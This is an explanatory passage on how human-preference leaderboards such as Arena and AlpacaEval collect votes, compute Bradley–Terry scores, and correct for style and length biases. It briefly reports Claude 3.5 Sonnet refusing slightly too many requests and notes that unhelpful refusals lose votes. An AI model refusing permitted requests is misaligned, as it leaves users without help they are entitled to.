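Experts have no special authority on tone, humour or how long an answer should be. The evaluators in HELM Instruct disagreed most about conciseness and understandability, and an expert wouldn't know from professional training whether a customer prefers two sentences or a list. For questions of taste, a team should ask people like its customers, or a broad panel of the public such as HUMAINE's.

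When a task needs both expert knowledge and many ratings, experts can write the rubric and check a sample of a model judge's marking. *EnterpriseVal* recommends a correction for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 answers. Experts mark a random 100 of them and pass 70, while the judge passes 82 of the same 100. The judge is too lenient by 12 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

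This removes the judge's average bias, but it may not save much expert time. If the judge and the experts disagree on 18 of the 100 answers, the standard error of the corrected figure is a little over 4 points, compared with 4.6 for the experts' 100 marks alone. The judge would have to agree with the experts far more often for its other 900 verdicts to add much information.

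## Collecting public votes and turning them into a ranking

In a public arena, each volunteer writes a prompt and judges the answers to it. This lets the organisers collect tens of thousands of comparisons per model, far more than most companies would pay experts to make. But the organisers can't choose the voters or the prompts, so they have to decide which votes to count and how to combine them.

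### One vote from start to finish

A visitor to Arena types any request, such as asking for a birthday cake recipe without eggs. The site supplies no ready-made prompts because its founders wanted requests as varied as those in real use. Two models answer side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide can keep chatting with both models and vote later.

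The site reveals the models' names as soon as the visitor votes. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast before the names appear affect the ranking, and that the site draws new models after every vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but votes on these comparisons don't count.

Since March 2026, the site has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes began to count in May. These battles tend to involve longer and harder requests, with more coding. They also introduced two biases: voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena removes both biases by estimating them along with the scores.

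### Choosing the pairs

An extra vote is more useful for a pair of models with few votes than for a pair with many. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in a research paper also called *Chatbot Arena*, therefore made each pair's chance of appearing proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its margin of error:

chance ∝ √(*v* / *n*) − √(*v* / (*n* + 1))

Here *n* is the number of votes the pair already has and *v* measures how much those votes vary. Among pairs with equally variable votes, one with 100 votes appears about 31 times as often as one with 1,000. In a simulation based on past votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate every pair's win rate to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. It saved much less in estimating each model's overall score (16,400 votes instead of 17,200).

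Under the current, simpler rules, each public model usually has the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. In the rest, a public model can face an unreleased model that a company is testing privately. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the ranking.

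Some pairs of models still meet far more often than others, because new models have had less time to collect votes and retired ones can't collect any more. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often that pair meets. If one pair has 2,000 votes and another has 200, each vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much. This stops common pairs from dominating the scores, but makes the scores less certain because they depend more on pairs with few votes.

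### Removing bad votes

Arena discards some votes before calculating scores. It removes about 10% because it keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts. It removes another few percent because the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name. Arena uses a language model to find these conversations.

Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues had earlier tested a way to find such people by comparing each vote with previous votes on the same pair. Suppose 99 people have voted on a pair and only 9 preferred the weaker model. A new voter who also prefers it gets a value of (9 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.1. The test adds up −2 ln(value) over a person's votes. Ten votes like this would total 46. The limit in the stricter version of the test is 35, so the site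 would treat the person as suspicious.

They tried the test on 25 people who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves endlessly, and on 25 ordinary voters. The stricter version caught 13 of the 25 bad voters and wrongly flagged one ordinary voter. A looser version caught 21 but wrongly flagged 8 ordinary voters. A filter like this therefore misses many careless voters or discards many good votes.

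### Sorting prompts into categories

Arena sorts prompts by subject and difficulty and publishes a separate ranking for each category. About a third of prompts count as "hard" and 5.5% as "expert", a category Arena added in November 2025. Eight other categories cover occupational fields, such as medicine and healthcare or legal and government work. The rules for a category can change. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts that only looked like code from the coding category, and it also applied the new rule to old votes.

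A model's win rate can vary widely by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. A model's overall score therefore depends partly on which topics visitors ask about.

### Calculating Bradley–Terry scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each chat model one score and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters. If models A and B have scores *R*_A and *R*_B, the probability that A wins is:

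P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. The 400 is a convention from chess. The formula in research papers often has *e* instead of 10 and leaves out the 400. Multiplying the scores in those papers by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Arena's scale.

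Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so the organisers have to choose the level of the scale. A score of 1500 is therefore only meaningful relative to the scores of other models in the same table.

To find the scores, the site looks for the set of numbers that makes the actual votes most probable. For each vote, let *p* be the predicted probability that A wins, and let *y* be 1 if A won and 0 if B won. Leaving out the weights, the best scores are those that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all votes of:

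*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 votes, the sum is highest when *p* is 0.6. The gap between the scores is then 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4), or about 70 points.

With more than two models, the scores have to fit several results at once. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. The best fit puts A 47 points above B, and B 47 points above C. This predicts that A wins 57% of votes against B and 63% against C. Neither prediction matches the actual 60%, but together they give A's actual total of 120 wins in 200 votes.

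This compromise lets the site compare models that voters have never compared directly. It also means the scores can't represent a circular result. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, any set of scores will get at least one pair wrong.

### Why the site stopped using online Elo

When the site opened in 2023, it used the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after each game:

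new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The number *K* controls how far one game can move a rating. This method gives recent games more influence, so the order of the games matters. Suppose two models both start at 1000, *K* is 32 and each wins once. If A wins the first vote, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. When B wins the second, A loses 17.5 points because B was rated lower, and A ends at 998.5, three points below B. If B had won the first vote, A would have finished three points ahead.

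This makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline, but a chat model with fixed parameters stays the same. A chess federation may also need to update ratings one game at a time, while the site had every vote in one place. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) explains that the organisers had found the ratings too variable, so they shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and combined the results. That produced stable ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide. In December 2023 they switched to Bradley–Terry, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. The ranking hardly changed, but the intervals became more accurate.

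The new method assumes that each model stays the same, so the site also began to list different versions of commercial models separately. Users had been complaining that GPT-4 had got worse, and the March 2023 version did score higher than the June version, at 1201 to 1152, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 57%. But the March version had left the site when the June version arrived, so the two had faced different voters and opponents. The organisers brought the March version back to collect 1,000 new votes, and it still did well. If a company changes a model without announcing it, the model's score will mix votes on two different models.

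### Ties

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which means setting *y* to 0.5 in the log-likelihood. A vote for "both are bad" also counts as a tie, so the scores don't reflect whether tied answers were excellent or useless.

Ties also make the scores harder to interpret. If there are no ties, an expected win rate of 56% means that voters prefer A 56% of the time and B 44% of the time. If 35% of votes are ties, and each tie counts as half a win for each model, the same rate means that voters prefer A about 38% of the time and B about 27%. Anyone checking a predicted win rate against new votes has to count ties in the same way.

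### Confidence intervals and rank spread

A score of 1527 ±10 has a 95% confidence interval from 1517 to 1537. Until July 2025, the site calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random samples from its votes, fitting new scores to each sample and measuring how much the scores varied. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing.

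For a model that has *n* votes against opponents of similar strength, a rough version of the margin is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × 174 × 2 / √*n* ≈ 680 / √*n*

A model with the minimum of 1,000 votes would have a margin of about 22 points, and halving that margin would take four times as many votes. Category rankings are less certain because they use fewer votes. A model with 44,000 votes has an overall margin of about 3 points, but if only 5.5% of those votes are on expert prompts, its margin in that category is about 14 points.

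These margins account only for random variation in which votes were collected, not for errors that more votes wouldn't fix, such as those caused by voters differing from a product's users.

Arena also reports a rank spread, the range of places a model could plausibly occupy. A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. Its worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval. If two models' rank spreads overlap, they count as tied, even though the site lists them in different places.

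### Reading the text ranking of November 2026

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Arena's text scores for 16–22 November. The last column below applies the Bradley–Terry formula to these scores.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Expected win rate of Gemini 4 Carbon against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51% |
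| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 54% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1488 ±4 | 44,364 | 56% |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 1482 ±5 | 34,708 | 56% |

Carbon is 39 points ahead of Kimi K3, so its expected win rate against Kimi K3 is 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. Against Neon, which is 14 points behind Carbon, it is 52%. The differences near the top are very small. Even when comparing the first model with the thirtieth, a visitor would often prefer the thirtieth or call a tie.

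To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, a reader can combine the two margins of error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For Carbon and Kimi K3, this gives √(10² + 4²), or about 11 points, so the true gap is probably between 28 and 50 points. Voters almost certainly prefer Carbon, but only slightly, since a gap of that size corresponds to a win rate of 54% to 57%.

Carbon and Argon are 7 points apart, with a margin of 11, so their order could easily be due to chance. Carbon's lead over Neon is about as large as the margin of 13.5. Under Arena's rule, Carbon could rank anywhere from first to third and Neon anywhere from first to tenth or lower, so describing Neon as third is misleadingly precise.

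Carbon also has the fewest votes of any model in the table. When many models have similar scores, the top one has probably had some luck, and luck affects a score more when there are few votes. Carbon's score may well fall a little as more votes arrive.

### Checking visitors' votes against experts

Chiang and colleagues tested whether visitors' votes agreed with more careful judgments. They took 160 battles for each of two pairs of models and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge the answers again. These "experts" didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

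| Who agreed | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Visitors and GPT-4 as judge | 75.6% | 75.6% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single right answer. Visitors agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other, mainly because the visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

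The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because visitors and experts both preferred GPT-4-Turbo most of the time. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the visitors' votes and 89.4% of expert 1's. Ignoring ties, two people who chose it independently at those rates would agree 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75% of the time. The visitors and expert 1 actually agreed 72.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. The other three visitor-expert agreement rates were about 5 to 12 percentage points above chance.

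A single visitor's vote is therefore weak evidence about which answer is better. On average, though, visitors and both experts preferred the same model in both comparisons. But the visitors' votes made the gap look smaller. Their 81.2% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B corresponds to a lead of about 254 points, while the experts' 86.9% and 89.4% correspond to about 330 and 370. Careless votes would have this effect, because they pull every win rate towards 50%. Some of the small gaps at the top of the current ranking might also be larger if every voter checked the facts.

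### Where one score per model falls short

Bradley–Terry scores predict how often one model will beat another, even if the two have rarely been compared. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They suspected that the predictions would fail for closely related models. Two versions of the same model give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better version should win more consistently than the scores predict. Votes between very different models depend more on taste.

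To measure this, they added a multiplier *k* to the formula, here on Arena's scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*k*(*R*_A − *R*_B) / 400))

The multiplier *k* is 1 for unrelated models, and a larger *k* means that votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. Leaving out ties, *k* was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

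A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half a win, as Arena does, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19, partly because related models tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models.

A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a result in the same direction, with a multiplier of 1.24 for versions, but it was too uncertain to establish the effect on its own. Votes in that set were more decisive when the two models' answers used similar wording. This fits the idea that voters focus on the remaining differences but doesn't prove it, since different people may also have been voting on different kinds of prompts.

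The effect hardly changes the ranking because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Correcting for it moved models by 2.2 points on average, and none by more than 8. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one, and who should compare the two directly instead of subtracting their scores. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

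### How few votes can change the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores to check that the order has changed.

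| Votes | Number removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena for images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena for web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena for search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

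On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those votes, the second-place version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote changes a model's score in proportion to how surprising the result is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

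MT-Bench's human ratings were much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this was because of its expert raters and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also compared only six models of very different strength, and a clear lead is harder to overturn whoever the voters are. The top of a ranking can also be fragile without anonymous voters. In the same test on 109,892 professional basketball games, removing only 17 games (0.015%) changed the top team.

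The test also looks for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, which is very different from losing a few at random. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) repeated the test with other kinds of changes. Reversing three carefully chosen votes changed the leader in the same Chatbot Arena data, but up to 30 random changes barely affected the overall ranking. A stricter test required the lower-ranked model to overtake its neighbour by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across the paper's datasets.

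Small gaps between neighbouring models are therefore unreliable, and a handful of votes may decide which model leads. The broad order is much more reliable, because neither random changes nor the correction for related models changed it much, and careless visitors still preferred the same models as the experts. In the November 2026 ranking, a reader can be fairly confident that voters prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Kimi K3, but not that they prefer Carbon to Gemini 4 Argon.

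### Arenas for code, search and agents

Arena now has separate rankings for several other kinds of work. In the web development arena, two models build a web page or an application from the same request, and the visitor votes for the better result. Since February 2026, Arena has ranked single-page projects separately from applications with many files, and in July it added a ranking for complete applications. These rankings still use Bradley–Terry scores, but each has its own scale, so a score of 1700 for web development can't be compared with a score of 1500 for text.

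The order of models can also be very different for text and front-end development. In the same week of November, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh for text but first for front-end development, with 1824 points. OpenAI had no model in the text top ten and four in the front-end top ten. The gaps between models were also larger for front-end development. IT之家 lists the 26th front-end model at 1650, which gives Fable 5.2 an expected win rate of 73% against it. For text, the first model's expected win rate against the 30th is only 56%. Visitors may find it easier to see that a web page doesn't work than to choose between two good written answers.

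The search arena compares models that can search the web. It also uses votes and Bradley–Terry scores. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control there by default because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

In the agent arena, which opened in June 2026, visitors give a single model a longer job, such as building a website or researching a subject, rather than voting between two answers. The model can search the web, write files and run commands. A session can last hundreds of turns, so asking someone to supervise and compare two models would be impractical. Arena assigns each session a model at random and compares the results across models. This way, a difference in the results should come from the model rather than from the kind of person who chose it.

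By November 2026, the score combined four measures, which Arena describes as follows:

- **Task completion:** how often users confirm that the job is done.
- **Praise against complaints:** whether users make more positive than negative comments during a task.
- **Steerability:** how well the model responds when a user corrects it.
- **Bash reliability:** how often the model avoids causing errors when it runs commands.

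The site calculates how far a model is above or below the average model on each of four measures, then takes the plain average of the four differences. For example, if users confirm success on 60% of a model's tasks, compared with 50% for the average model, the difference on that measure is +10. If the other three differences are +6, +2 and −2, the model's net improvement is 4 percentage points. In the week of 16–22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 27.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.1%.

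These figures depend heavily on how Arena defines each measure. Steerability originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a correction, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed this in September 2026. In October it changed the measure of command errors for a similar reason, and many models' scores changed. Arena also chose to give all four measures equal weight, but a company that mainly cares about finished work might look only at task completion.

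A model's score also depends on which other models are included, since adding a strong model raises the average and lowers the others' scores. The system may depart from random assignment by switching to another model when a response seems likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps the visitor but could hide some of an unreliable model's failures.

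## Checking how style, voters and rising standards affect the votes

More votes can't correct a bias that most voters share. Voters may prefer longer answers regardless of content, ask mostly about a few subjects, or become harder to please as models improve. Researchers have found signs of all three in Arena's votes, and ways to partly correct for them.

### How style wins votes

People often penalise poor style more than factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd-workers, experts and model judges compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

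*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that assertive answers also get better ratings and that raters give too little weight to factual errors. An answer that confidently states the wrong drug dose might therefore beat one that gives the right range but admits some doubt.

Replacing the voters with a model judge doesn't solve the problem. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) assembled a large collection of standard tests to see whether the models that model judges prefer also do better on concrete measures. They found no correlation.

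LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, examined the effect of tone. A language model sorted Arena answers into five groups, from very negative to very positive. One very positive answer, to a visitor who asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk, included the phrase "a very specific and delightful question" and a row of emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

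Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones, in 65% of cases. Arena suggests that some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them and liked the answers that did so properly.

These win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, because some of the cheerful models may have won for other reasons. When LMArena estimated the effects of model, tone, length and formatting together, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis made almost no difference.

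### GPT-4o mini and the style correction

In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that soon ranked near the top of the arena. The electronics site EEWorld reported that it was at one point tied for first with the full-size GPT-4o. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* argued that nobody would expect GPT-4o mini to be near the top three in a ranking of peak ability.

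LMSYS released 1,000 of GPT-4o mini's battles to show how it had won. Lambert read some of them, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and noticed that GPT-4o mini broke its answers into lists and short lines, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

The following month, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how models would rank if their answers were alike in length and formatting. For each vote, it compares the two answers on four features: the number of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. It expresses each difference as a share of the total:

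difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

If answer A has 500 tokens and answer B has 520, the difference divided by the total is −20 / 1,020, or −0.02. If A has 20 and B has 40, it is −20 / 60, or −0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but a reader would hardly notice it in the longer answers. LMSYS then rescales the four features to compare their effects.

The next step is to add these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

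ln(odds that A wins) = *R*_A − *R*_B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄

Each *z* is the rescaled difference on one feature, and each *γ* measures how strongly that feature affects votes. The regression estimates the *γ*s and the models' scores together. The adjusted ranking uses only the scores, which is equivalent to setting every *z* to zero.

The regression can separate the effect of a model from the effect of its style because the length of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes when A's answer is one unit longer on the rescaled measure, and in 48% when it is one unit shorter. The log-odds of A winning are 0.41 and −0.08. Their midpoint, 0.16, corresponds to a 54% win rate for answers of equal length. One unit of length changes the log-odds by about 0.24, the distance from the midpoint to either figure.

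If A's answer is the longer one in 90% of the votes, its uncorrected win rate is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 48, or 58.8%, which is a lead of 62 points on Arena's scale. The correction reduces the lead to 0.16 × 174, or 28 points. A is still ahead, but more than half of its lead came from length.

In the actual votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of the time. That advantage equals 43 points, slightly more than the gap between the first and 22nd models in the November 2026 ranking.

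The table shows how the correction changed some models' overall ranks in August 2024.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

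After the correction for style, GPT-4o mini fell five places overall and seven on hard prompts, where it went from fourth to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth overall and to a tie for first on hard prompts. This supports the suspicion that style had raised GPT-4o mini's rank. But ChatGPT-4o stayed first throughout, so a model's lead in the uncorrected ranking need not depend on these style features.

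Correcting for formatting alone lowered GPT-4o mini more than correcting for length alone, even though length had the largest coefficient. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so when the regression leaves out length, the list coefficient picks up some of length's effect and rises from 0.031 to 0.111. This makes it hard to tell how much of the model's fall was due to length and how much to formatting.

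The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. A worked solution to a reasoning problem is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right, but the regression accounts for length but not correctness, so it can attribute the solution's wins to length. Refusals are usually short, so the correction may make the opposite error and treat part of the loss from an unhelpful refusal as a penalty for brevity.

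LMSYS acknowledged that analysing past votes can't rule out such problems and hoped to run randomised trials, which could, for instance, show visitors the same content at different lengths. Other public rankings face the same difficulty. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

### AlpacaEval and length control

AlpacaEval uses a similar correction for a model judge. Its 805 instructions were chosen to resemble what people asked Alpaca, an early chat model. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline for every comparison. The judge gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

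Before the correction, a model could raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against itself was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

ln(odds that the model wins) = *θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d* / *s*) + *ψγ*

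Here *θ* measures how much better or worse the model is than the baseline, and *d* is the difference in length between the two answers. Dividing by *s*, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. Because tanh flattens out, a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as only 0.96. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others.

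The length-controlled win rate is the win rate the formula predicts when *d* is zero. For example, if *θ* is −0.4, *φ* is 0.8 and the instruction term is left out, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has log-odds of winning of −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, or a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate is 40%, so the model is clearly worse than the baseline when their answers are equally long.

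The correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It narrowed the range less for some other models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% before the correction and from 21.6% to 33.8% after it. The variation was smaller relative to the new, higher average, but the instruction to be concise or detailed still changed the result by about 12 percentage points.

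The correction also changed the ranking. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel had won 34.9% of comparisons, against 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long. With length controlled, Snorkel's model won 30.0% and GPT-4 won 30.2%. Several open models also fell in the ranking, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's preference for length.

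Correcting the win rate for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The arena scores had no style correction at the time, so the result suggests that the judge favored longer answers even more than the voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected win rate measures only quality.

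A developer can still exploit the corrected score, for example by cutting every answer to a few characters except those that do well against the baseline. The regression then attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard in the regression reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

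*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions about length. Asking it for longer or shorter answers made its length-controlled win rate vary from 23% to 29%.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported an arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was different from the version people could download.

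The chat version ranked second, or fifth with style control on. The arena's organisers released more than 2,000 of its battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the organisers tested it.

Style control moved the chat version down three places, while replacing it with the downloadable version lowered the ranking by 30. The four style features probably missed much of what the tuning had changed. Tone may be one of the changes they missed, because the chat version also dropped when LMArena corrected for sentiment and emojis.

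The rank of 32nd should also be read with some caution, because many scores were close together. For example, the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but few people would have chosen it over Claude for that reason.

Style-controlled scores are comparable only with other style-controlled scores. With style control, the chat version scored 1307, 110 points below the figure Meta had announced. It lost only three places, so the correction must have lowered many other leading models' scores as well.

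The rules didn't forbid customised versions, and the entry's full name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But visitors weren't told that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and they promised to update their policies.

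A buyer can avoid this problem by checking that the exact name and version in the ranking match those on offer. This is especially important because Meta said it was experimenting with many versions.

### Should style count?

Style is part of what people want from an answer. Someone following a recipe on a phone will probably find numbered steps easier to follow than a long paragraph, and a worried patient may need a kind tone. Style control removes such advantages by comparing models as if their answers had the same length and formatting, although their actual answers differ in both.

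But voters also reward presentation at the expense of correctness. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,000 arena battles over math problems with definite answers, using two language models to check the solutions. In 23% of the battles, only one answer was right, and voters picked it just 74% of the time. Voters tended to choose the wrong answer on complex formulas and precise calculations, such as taxes and discounts.

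When both answers were right, visitors still chose a winner 56% of the time. The two answers in these pairs usually differed a lot in style, so style may have decided many of the votes. Among the winning answers, 50% were notably concise and 48% gave extra explanation. A single coefficient for length averages across people and questions, some of which favor short answers and others long ones.

A style that wins one vote may also become tiresome in daily use. *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*, a news digest, notes that OpenAI had to withdraw a "cloying" update to GPT-4o.

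The choice between the corrected and uncorrected scores depends mainly on whether the reader can change the model's style. A company that writes its own system prompt can ask any model for short, plain answers, so it has little reason to favor one for its default formatting. Someone who will use the model as it comes has more reason to look at the uncorrected score. If the two scores differ a lot, that is a good reason to read some of the answers.

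Evaluators who write their own prompts can also specify how long answers should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests leave the desired length unclear, and that stating it removes the ambiguity. For example, a team testing a cooking assistant could ask every model for a recipe of at most 150 words. Raters would then compare answers of similar length, and a model that ignored the limit would fail part of the task.

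### What visitors ask

Jung and colleagues sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by the subject of the prompt. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. More than 1,000 consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there", and visitors chose a winner in 79% of these battles although the answers were often almost the same. In another 205 prompts, visitors asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", a popular trick question.

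Rankings differed considerably between subjects. The rankings for applied engineering, home maintenance and a few other subjects each had a rank correlation of more than 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

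Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose the subjects they care about and give each one a weight. A small example shows what this can do:

| | Coding | Cooking | Average with 75% coding | Average with 10% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X's win rate | 60% | 45% | 56% | 47% |
| Model Y's win rate | 50% | 58% | 52% | 57% |

Model X leads if most prompts are about code, and Model Y leads if most are about cooking. Both averages are correct, but a team building a cooking assistant should use the last column. The tool also shows the prompts behind each result, so the team can check whether the "cooking" prompts are about planning a family dinner or pasta trivia.

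Ten people with experience in developing or evaluating AI tried the tool, enough to show how people use it but not whether it helps them choose better models. Results for a single subject are less certain because they rest on fewer votes, as with Arena's own categories. A model's opponents may also have been stronger on one subject than on another.

### Who votes

Reweighting subjects doesn't change who voted, and Arena's self-selected visitors may not resemble a product's customers. HUMAINE, a study by Petrova and colleagues, instead recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters.

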